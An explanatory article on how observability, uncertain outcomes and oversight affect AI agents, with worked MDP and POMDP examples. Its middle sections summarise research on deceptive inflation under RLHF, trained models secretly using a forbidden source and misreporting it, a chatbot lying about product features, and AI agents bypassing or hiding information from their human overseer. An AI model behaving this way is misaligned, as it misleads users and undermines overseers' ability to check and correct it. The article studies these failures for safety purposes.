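# Environment complexity for AI agents: partial observability, uncertain outcomes, change and other actors

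## What makes an agent's environment simple or complex

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its environment is everything outside the agent that it can perceive or affect, including people and other agents. A chess program's environment is a board and an opponent. A program that answers a company's email has a larger environment, which includes the mailbox, the customers who write in, the databases the program can query, and any other software changing those databases at the same time. Environment complexity refers to the features that make some environments harder to act well in than others. These include how much of the situation the agent can see, how reliably its actions produce the expected results, whether anything changes while it works, how many options it has, and who else is involved.

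The vocabulary predates current agents. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook, describes an agent as anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators. A software agent perceives inputs such as keystrokes, file contents and network packets. An LLM agent, which is a large language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop, also fits the description.

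Suppose such an agent handles refunds for an online shop. Customers report that a parcel never arrived, and the agent decides whether they get their money back. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including whether each of those parcels really went missing. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, possibly with noise. Here it might be only the customer's message and a tracking record. The *actions* are to pay the claim, refuse it, or ask the carrier what happened. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The *horizon* is the number of steps the agent acts for, which might be two for a single claim and many thousands for a year of claims.

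*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent's policy as a mapping from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability for each possible next action. The model's parameters determine this mapping, which people can't read directly. Most of the actions are text.

### The Markov decision process

The standard way to write such a situation down is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Decision Processes*, a section of their own textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth give it four parts:

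- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, a, s′), the expected immediate reward for that move, negative if the move is costly

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent also observes the state before it acts. If it receives only partial or noisy observations, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over time, usually giving later ones less weight, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from any state.

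Poole and Mackworth's example has two states and two actions. Sam starts each weekend healthy or sick, and can relax or party. Partying always brings more immediate reward, 10 against 7 when healthy and 2 against 0 when sick. But it gives a healthy Sam a 30% chance of falling sick, against 5% for relaxing, and a sick Sam a 10% chance of recovering, against 50%. With γ at 0.8, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, giving up a reward of 2 now for a better chance of recovering. The healthy case is close, with a long-run value of 35.71 for partying and 35.10 for relaxing, so an error in the transition probabilities can change the best policy. If the estimated risk of falling sick after partying were 40%, relaxing would come out ahead in both states.

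An MDP is a designer's description of an environment, and it can leave things out. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many modern environments violate the Markov assumption, particularly those that involve language, memory or tools. For example, a customer's remark from three messages ago may affect what happens next, even if the designer didn't include it in the state. The designer can fix this by treating the whole conversation as the state, but that vastly increases the number of states.

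### The refund desk in its simplest form

The refund desk fits the same model, with costs in place of rewards. A correct decision costs nothing, paying a false claim costs 100, refusing an honest one costs 300, and asking the carrier costs 5.

| | Pay | Refuse | Ask the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claim | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| False claim | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The figures are invented, but such imbalances are common. Poole and Mackworth note in *Designing Agents* that some applications tolerate one type of error much better than the other. A shop that wrongly refuses an honest customer may lose that customer for good, while a shop that accepts a false claim loses one parcel.

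In the simple version, the agent sees which claims are false. Paying or refusing always closes a claim, nothing changes while the agent deliberates, no claim affects another, and customers do not adjust their behaviour to the agent's decisions. The agent can pay, refuse or ask the carrier, and there are two kinds of open claim, so there are nine possible policies. The best one pays honest claims, refuses false ones and costs nothing. Paying everything costs 100 for each false claim, and refusing everything costs 300 for each honest one. Asking the carrier is useless here because the agent already knows the answer. Asking also leaves the state unchanged, so an agent whose policy is to ask would keep asking and never close the claim.

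This desk is simple because the agent can easily avoid wrongly refusing a customer. A two-line lookup table could run it. The stakes don't affect how simple it is, since a wrong refusal would cost the same 300 in a far more complex version.

### The textbook features

Russell and Norvig sort environments by the features below, each of which ranges from simple to complex. Li and colleagues apply four of them (observability, outcomes, range of values and other actors) to current test environments for LLM agents.

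| Feature | Simple end | Complex end |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Full: the agent has access to the complete state (chess) | Partial: some of the state is missing or noisy (WebArena, a set of working test websites where the agent sees only the open tab or part of a page) |
| Outcomes | Deterministic: state and action fix the next state (a crossword) | Stochastic: the same action can lead to different states (driving a taxi whose tyre may burst) |
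| Change over time | Static: nothing changes while the agent deliberates (a crossword) | Dynamic: the world moves on in the meantime (a taxi in traffic) |
| Link between decisions | Episodic: each decision stands alone (spotting defective parts on an assembly line) | Sequential: a decision can affect all later ones (chess) |
| Range of values | Discrete: a finite set of states or actions (chess) | Continuous: values vary smoothly (steering angles) |
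| Other actors | One agent (SWE-bench, where a model repairs faults in software) | Several agents (poker) |

Chess is at the simple end of some rows and the complex end of others, which is typical, while taxi driving is at the complex end of every row. A physical environment can be simpler than a digital one. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting is constant, all the parts are familiar, and the robot can only accept or reject them. They contrast it with a program that gathers news on the internet, an environment they think rivals the physical world in complexity.

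Several of the classifications depend on how the task is defined. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the job is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, and sequential if it includes ordering tests and following the patient through treatment. It involves one agent if the system has only the disease to deal with, and more than one if it must also handle "recalcitrant patients and skeptical staff". Russell and Norvig count something as another agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing an objective whose value depends on what the first agent does. By that test, a customer who files a false claim whatever the refund desk does can be treated as part of the environment, but one who changes their story after learning which stories get paid is another agent.

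These features are not independent. A deterministic environment can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. Poole and Mackworth note in *Agent Design Space* that, conversely, one can model a random outcome as a deterministic one that depends on something unobserved. For example, parcel losses may look random to the shop if it can't see that one driver keeps stealing them.

Russell and Norvig also distinguish between known and unknown environments, though they say this strictly describes what the agent or its designer knows, not the environment itself. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards. Someone trying a new video game may see the entire game state but not know what the buttons do.

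Poole and Mackworth's own list is longer, with ten "dimensions of complexity", but only three of them describe the environment directly: uncertainty in sensing, uncertainty about the effects of actions, and the number of agents. The other seven concern the agent's construction, knowledge or goals, such as how far ahead it plans, whether it has to learn, and how much computation it can use. *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*, which contains a 2006 version of the list, presents each dimension as a simplifying assumption and describes much of the history of AI as starting from the simple case and adding complexity along one dimension or another. Poole and Mackworth left out the discrete–continuous distinction because, they argued, an intelligent agent will need both kinds of variable. If all the assumptions hold, deciding what to do reduces to finding a path through a graph of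 states. They judge that uncertainty in sensing probably has the greatest effect of all the complications on how hard the reasoning becomes.

### Complexity of the place and complexity of the system

Guidance for organisations has adopted nearly all of the textbook list. *AI Agents in Action*, a white paper that the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini and published in November 2025, cites Russell and Norvig when it introduces the idea of an agent's environment. It defines a complex environment as one where the agent acts under uncertainty, with incomplete or noisy information, unpredictable outcomes, changing conditions, continuous actions or states, and other agents whose behaviour affects the results. In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, "predictable and static outcomes", independent episodes and a finite set of states or actions, and it need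 not consider other actors.

Both definitions describe extremes, and much real work falls between them. The Forum's case study of a robot vacuum cleaner rates the home as "moderate" because obstacles occasionally move, but neither definition gives criteria for that rating.

In the Forum's fraud-detection example, an agent in online banking can see transaction data and each user's history, but not what users intend or which tactics fraudsters are hiding. Its decisions are sequential, since each detection refines later risk assessments. The setting changes fast, and human reviewers and other security systems must keep monitoring it. The Forum also calls the setting stochastic because fraud methods and user behaviour vary. That label is debatable, since Russell and Norvig ignore uncertainty that comes purely from other agents' actions when they decide whether an environment is deterministic.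 They would attribute much of this variation to other actors. The distinction matters in practice because a fraudster, unlike a chance event such as a burst tyre, may well have studied the bank.

In 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, had used nearly the same phrase for something different. It divides a system's "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Environmental complexity is defined as how complex the environments are in which the system can achieve its goal. The indicators are whether those environments cross domains, involve many stakeholders, require long periods of operation or call for several external tools. In this sense, a system that plays any board game expertly has more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess.

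So the Forum treats complexity as a property of the place of deployment, while OpenAI treats it as a property of the system that rises as the system improves. On OpenAI's measure, the all-round player keeps its high score even if its owner has it play nothing but chess, and the chess program keeps its low score even if someone enters it in a tournament of unfamiliar games, where it will fail. Anyone who reads "high environmental complexity" in an assessment therefore needs to know whether it means a difficult setting or a capable system. In the board-game example, breadth also raises the score, although it isn't one of the textbook features. A system that could play more games would score higher even if none of the extra games were more complex than chess on any row of the table.

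The Forum's sense seems the better starting point for deployment decisions, because a deployer can examine the setting before the agent goes in and can often change it. The deployer can then use the OpenAI sense to judge whether the system's range covers that setting.

### Goals, autonomy, authority and predictability

Luo and colleagues separate the environment from the goal by splitting the MDP in two. The states, actions and transition probabilities make up the environment, and the reward function, starting conditions, discount factor and horizon make up the task. One maze can host several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Likewise, the refund desk could make its agent's goal more complex without changing the environment, by asking it to treat every region alike and answer within a day as well as keep costs down.

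The split is not entirely clean, because a change of goal can move the same desk from one end of the observability row to the other. Russell and Norvig call an environment "effectively fully observable" when the agent can detect everything relevant to its choice of action, and relevance depends on how its performance is measured. If the shop's only goal were to answer every message within a day, the agent's inability to tell honest claims from false ones would no longer matter.

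The Forum defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to decide when and how to act towards a goal without human guidance. (Russell and Norvig use the word for an agent's reliance on its own percepts over its designer's prior knowledge.) The refund agent has more autonomy if it settles claims alone than if a clerk confirms each decision, but the claims are equally hard to judge.

Authority is the set of actions that an agent has permission to take, from read-only access up to full administrative control. It overlaps slightly with the environment in Luo and colleagues' formal model, which counts the available actions as part of the environment. If the agent loses permission to refuse claims, its environment shrinks by one action under this model, but it can't see any more than before and the customers are no easier to predict. So it makes sense that the Forum treats less authority and a more constrained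 setting as separate remedies.

Predictability, as the Forum defines it, is whether an agent produces the same outputs from the same inputs. This is easily confused with the predictability of outcomes, partly because writers use "deterministic" for both. A thermostat follows a fixed rule even when the weather is unpredictable. An LLM agent that tidies a folder may choose different files to delete on two identical runs, although the effect of each deletion is predictable. The Forum rates its robot vacuum cleaner as having medium autonomy, low authority, a moderate environment and deterministic behaviour, despite a note that the vacuum "may follow unspecified routes".

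## Partial observability: what the agent and its overseer cannot see

The refund desk was simple because the agent could see which claims were false. An agent in a real shop has to pay or refuse each claim without being able to see whether it is false.

The overseer, the person or system that supervises the agent and can correct or stop it, often sees even less. At the refund desk, the overseer might be a manager who reads a weekly list of claims paid and refused. An agent that sees too little makes avoidable mistakes. If the overseer also sees too little, it can miss those mistakes and even end up training the agent to hide them.

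### The POMDP and the belief update

A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP and adds two things:

- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

The agent never receives the state itself. What it can keep is a *belief*, written b(s), which is the probability it assigns to each state given everything it has seen. Suppose it holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. For each possible new state s′, Bayes' rule gives

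P(s′ | o, a, b) = P(o | s′, a, b) × P(s′ | a, b) / P(o | a, b)

The first factor on top is just O(o | s′, a), because the observation depends only on the new state and the action. The second is the chance of having reached s′ before taking the observation into account. To get it, the agent adds up the ways of arriving there from each old state, weighted by how likely that old state was. The new belief is therefore

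b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. An agent with a correct model can therefore forget the rest of its history without losing anything useful, and the belief can serve as the state of a new, fully observed MDP. But even a problem with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs, which is one reason exact planning in POMDPs takes so much computation.

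### When a check is worth its price

Asking the carrier was useless in the simple refund desk, but now it provides some evidence. Suppose the carrier's record reads "delivered" for 90% of false claims and 20% of honest ones, since drivers sometimes leave parcels at the wrong door. Asking doesn't change whether a claim is honest, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims are false, and 90 of those have a "delivered" record. The other 900 claims are true, and 180 of them have the same record. So 90 of the 270 "delivered" records belong to false claims, and seeing one raises the chance of a false claim from 10% to one third. Paying then costs 33 on average (a third of 100) and refusing costs 200 (two thirds of 300), so the agent should still pay. It should also pay if the record doesn't read "delivered". Since the check can't change the decision, the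 agent wastes the 5 it spends on it.

If 50% of claims are false, paying everyone costs 50 per claim and refusing everyone costs 150. At that rate, a "delivered" record raises the chance that a claim is false to 82%, which makes refusing it cheaper than paying. Out of 100 claims, the agent refuses 45 false ones and 10 honest ones, and pays 40 honest ones and 5 false ones. Refusing the 10 honest claims costs 3,000 and paying the 5 false ones costs 500, which averages 35 per claim over all 100. The check adds 5 per claim, for a total of 40.

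The *value of information* is the amount by which a piece of information lowers the expected cost of the best decision, before subtracting its price. It can't be negative for an agent deciding alone, because the agent could always ignore what it learned. In this example, refusing has the lower expected cost only when the chance of a false claim exceeds 75%, so a check has value only if its result could move the agent's estimate across that threshold. The value is 15 when half the claims are false and zero when a tenth are.

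| Share of false claims | Best choice without the record | Cost per claim | Cost per claim with the record, including its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | Pay | 50 | 40 |
| 75% | Either | 75 | 27.50 |
| 97% | Refuse | 9 | 14 |

Checking is worthwhile when between about 43% and 94% of claims are false. An agent that always checks wastes money when the share is outside that range, and one that never checks does badly when it is inside.

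The saving at 50% depends heavily on the cost figures. With the record, the agent refuses 10 honest customers in every 100 claims, whereas it refused none without it. The model assumes that losing an honest customer costs the shop 300. If the true cost is more than 400, paying everyone is cheaper.

An agent can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Each independent "delivered" record multiplies the odds of a false claim by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). Starting from 10%, three of them would raise the chance to 91%, well above the threshold for refusing. But an agent that asks the carrier three times gets the same database entry each time, so the chance is still one third, and refusing would cost 200 on average instead of 33. To prevent this, the designer has to make the carrier's entry part of the state, so that a repeated answer doesn't change the agent's belief.

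### How an LLM agent handles hidden state

Li and colleagues' LLM agent acts on its history and has no explicit belief. For the refund agent, the history is the conversation so far plus its tools' results. A complete history is enough to calculate the belief, but the agent doesn't have to calculate it. Whether it treats a "delivered" record as a one-in-three chance of fraud or as near proof therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

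The history is often incomplete, too. The software around the model determines which tools it can call, how many lines of a long log it sees, and when a summary replaces old messages. In POMDP terms, the developer writes part of the observation function. If the refund software passes on the word "delivered" but drops the driver's photo of the doorstep, the agent is worse informed than it needs to be, and the shop can fix that by changing only the software.

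An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask someone or guess, and training affects which of these it does. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models factual questions, some requiring several steps. The models had a permitted search tool and access to a forbidden source that held the correct answers. At first they used the forbidden source less than 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task, all three used it at least 99.7% of the time, and the share of questions they answered correctly by permitted means fell to zero, from 16% to 33% before training. In 5% to 15% of cases, the trained models also presented the forbidden material as an ordinary search result.

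The reward there depended only on the answer, not on how the model found it. When the researchers added a second model that read the whole record of each attempt, and trained it to expose forbidden use, such use fell to zero and correct answers by permitted means rose to between 38% and 47%. Access to the record wasn't enough without this training, since the same monitor left forbidden use at between 25% and 97% when untrained.

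Training for task success did not drive deception to nearly 100% on every task, although the paper's summary says it did. In a role-play test where the agent had to decide whether to admit a bad motive or a past mistake, this training raised the deception rate of Google's Gemma model from 88% to 93%. In the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, the rate fell from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%.

### Ratings based on a partial view

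Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters choose the better of two attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the agent to score well on that reward model. Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything and are "Boltzmann-rational", which means they make mistakes, but fewer when the difference in value is larger. Under these assumptions, enough comparisons reveal the value of every attempt up to an added constant, which is sufficient to find the best policy.

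In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the rater sees only part of what the agent did, such as a log file. In their model, the agent sees the full state. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges each attempt by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these judgements as if they came from someone who saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to the rater.

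In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also attempt the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then doesn't appear in the log, which subtracts another 1 because the user dislikes it. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5 in total.

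Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or failure. The rater then values a silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the result look better by 2, even though it makes the result worse by 1.

| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Value to the rater | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Value to the rater |
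|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.40 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.50 | 3.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.50 | −3.40 | −2.86 |

With even odds, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, even though showing them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if, on average, it makes the rater overestimate the agent's work more than the reference policy does and also gets a higher score from the rater.

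On the right of the table, CUDA will probably fail and the rater is very suspicious of silent logs. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater would see that as a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects a policy that tries to install CUDA with the log visible, even though the attempt fails nine times out of ten. This is *overjustification*, where a policy reduces how much the rater underestimates it at the expense of true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

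Their main theorem is that whenever RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't one that RLHF would have chosen, the RLHF policy exhibits at least one of these two failures relative to the optimal one. One can see why with a little algebra. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as it looks to the rater. Let E⁺ be the rater's average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then for any policy,

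J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with the truly optimal policy, the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger too. Either E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. This argument holds even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often RLHF goes wrong in practice.

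The result depends on the assumptions that each state always produces the same observation, that the rater is Boltzmann-rational, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for them. Because observations depend only on the state, the agent can't simply tell the rater that everything went well. Real raters are less rational than the Boltzmann assumption implies. Lang and colleagues regard that assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

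When the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, a suspicious enough rater would solve the problem. Showing errors earns a higher rating than hiding them once the rater thinks a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure. When the installation succeeds a tenth of the time, no fixed level of suspicion works. An attempt with errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better-looking log if it succeeds, so the rater always prefers it to stopping. An ideal rater who knew exactly which policy the agent was following would judge it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

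The designer could instead build the rater's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. The method found the right policy in three of them, though one of those successes was luck by their own analysis. It failed in the case on the left of the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal how differently the user values the two.

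This repair also requires knowing what raters believe, but nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features that people care about. In a 2017 experiment they discuss, a robot hand won approval by hovering in front of a ball, because on video it appeared to be holding the ball. If the designers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré prove that this method fully recovers the rater's values if the available observations produce beliefs varied enough to separate all the relevant combinations of features. They suggest using large AI models to approximate the rater's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

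Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem with language models in *RLHS*. Their chatbot advised customers, played by a larger model, who were choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, so the customers had to rely on what it told them. True utility was scored as 0 if the customers bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

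When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. When customers instead learned the simulated outcome of their purchase before rating, both measures rose. The experiment doesn't directly test Lang and colleagues' theorem, which excludes cases where the chatbot's own words shape what the rater believes. If anything, that influence makes the incentive to mislead easier to act on. Delaying ratings until the outcome is known is practical for a television, whose faults show up quickly, but much less so for advice whose results take years to appear.

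### An agent that doesn't wait for permission

Besides rating an agent's actions afterwards, an overseer can step in beforehand. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is a simple model of this. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, wait for her to decide, or switch itself off. Suppose the robot wants what she wants but is unsure of the action's value to her, U. It gets the average of U if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, she allows the action only when U is positive, so it gets the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. That can't be worse than either alternative, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

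The argument relies on the human knowing U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They found that an AI with exactly the human's goals may then do better by bypassing her. In their File Deletion Game, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI has code to do this and knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

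| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0 because the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0 because it is worth 2 there. The pair earn 1 per game on average.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are now 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. Part of the benefit is that she can now infer that the code is modern from the fact that the AI asked.

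In this game, requiring the AI always to wait lowers the average payoff by 0.75. There would be no reduction if the AI could tell her which code it had, because she would then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always waits. The same is true if she already knows everything the AI knows. But if she knows nothing that the AI doesn't, there is an optimal arrangement in which it never waits.

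Garber and colleagues show that narrowing the gap in knowledge between the AI and the human can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Extra information never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together, but reaching it may involve less oversight. Garber and colleagues also construct games with limited communication in which allowing the AI one more possible message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

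These results assume a single round, a rational human, free feedback and rules that both sides know. They also assume that the AI has exactly the human's goals, which is the hardest condition to verify in a real system. In the File Deletion Game, the human benefits when the AI bypasses her, but an AI with different goals might also bypass her, and she couldn't tell from the bypass alone which kind of AI she had. A deployer may therefore reasonably prefer an agent that always waits for the human, and accept losing that benefit.

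In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes an agent of roughly this kind. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. This doesn't contradict Garber and colleagues, because the agent doesn't simply maximise the payoff it shares with the human. In the File Deletion Game, it would presumably wait every time and settle for 1 if it had no way to describe the code.

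### Hiding information for the human's benefit

An assistant can also affect what the human sees before she decides. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goals, although only she knows exactly what they are. This setting is formally a Dec-POMDP, a version of a POMDP in which several agents with a shared goal act on separate observations.

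Sharing the human's goals can remove an assistant's incentive to hide errors. In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she wouldn't run it, because it is worth −0.5 on average. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, because it gains from her making a good decision rather than from her having a good opinion of its work. The RLHF agent in the earlier example hid its failures.

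But even this assistant sometimes has reason to hide information from the human. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world but gave the human more information. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list so that she picks one that works.

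This is consistent with the rule from the refund desk, that information can't have negative value, once one looks at the assistant's whole policy. A person who doesn't know why versions are missing learns less from the shorter list, but if she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible ones, she learns more, because the list shows which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always some optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't reduce what the human can learn. They also prove that the assistant never needs to take even one interfering action if it knows nothing the human doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty.

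These guarantees assume that the human acts optimally. Emmons and colleagues give two examples of what can happen when she doesn't. In one, she chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant is trying to learn whether she generally prefers machines built around graphics processors. Both computers are built around ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal nothing about that preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This display is false, even if it helps the assistant serve her later. The assistant has no incentive to do this if she can tell it what she prefers.

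In the other example, she makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. She must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual page, or only which is better from a short summary. With the manual, she often chooses wrongly when the difference is just 1, and her average payoff is about 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average, so she chooses it more reliably and gets about 3.93. The assistant should therefore show her the summary, though the gain is under 2% and depends on a particular model of human error that Emmons and colleagues haven't tested on people.

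They also simulated a human choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide from her. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one that only she could see and one that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew that she didn't, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what she knows about it. When her choices were close to random, it was best to hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her.

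Emmons and colleagues doubt that a free and unlimited message channel solves the problem in practice, even though most assistants can already write to their users, because reading messages takes time and people sometimes misunderstand them. They suggest that assistants could disclose when they are hiding something and let the user override it. For the list of CUDA versions, one line saying that the assistant had removed the incompatible ones would be enough.

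## Uncertain outcomes and actions that cannot be undone

The refund agent pays a claim by calling a payment tool over a network, and the call can fail. Even if the agent judges the claim correctly, it can leave the customer unpaid or pay twice.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose 5% of calls to the payment tool time out, meaning no reply arrives. The transition probabilities of an MDP describe this kind of chance. A new agent may also not know whether the tool times out on 5% of calls or 15%. Statisticians call chance in the world *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance of the odds *epistemic* uncertainty.

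More data improves the agent's estimate of the timeout rate but doesn't prevent timeouts. After 5 timeouts in 100 calls, the estimate could easily be wrong by 4 percentage points. After 500 in 10,000, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, but the next call is still 5% likely to time out. To change that, the shop needs a better tool or a new kind of observation. For example, if the timeouts all happen while the bank restarts its servers at midnight, an agent that can check the time can avoid them.

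The rates of rare events take the longest to learn. If an agent has done no serious damage in 300 runs, its true rate of serious damage could still be as high as about 1%. A developer needs about 30,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

### When small error rates compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step then completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent must be about 99.95% reliable at each step, so it can make only about a twentieth as many mistakes.

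In practice, mistakes often cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average success rate is still 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. Recovery can make an even bigger difference. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and completes 90% of 100-step tasks.

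*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with the results of 19 models. The models completed chains of up to 20 tasks in simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Success fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on chains of 20, or 61% counting the chains that no model completed. That was still 33 percentage points better than multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks would predict. One likely reason is that few of the tasks depended on each other. Successful runs on the longest chains took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per task, so there were fewer separate chances to fail than the length suggests. Of the failed runs, 77% had brought the service to the correct final state and went wrong only in reporting the answer.

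*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which errors in a model's history make further errors more likely. It estimates that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the set of agent tasks. Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that poor recovery makes success fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. But the constant-rate formula, pⁿ, already assumes no recovery, so poor recovery can't fully explain the faster fall. The chance of a first mistake would also have to rise as the task went on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law, which seems right.

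### Succeeding every time

A shop that gets the same kind of claim every day needs an agent that handles it correctly every day. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced *pass^k* to measure this consistency. It is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the similar-looking *pass@k* as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is a much more lenient measure.

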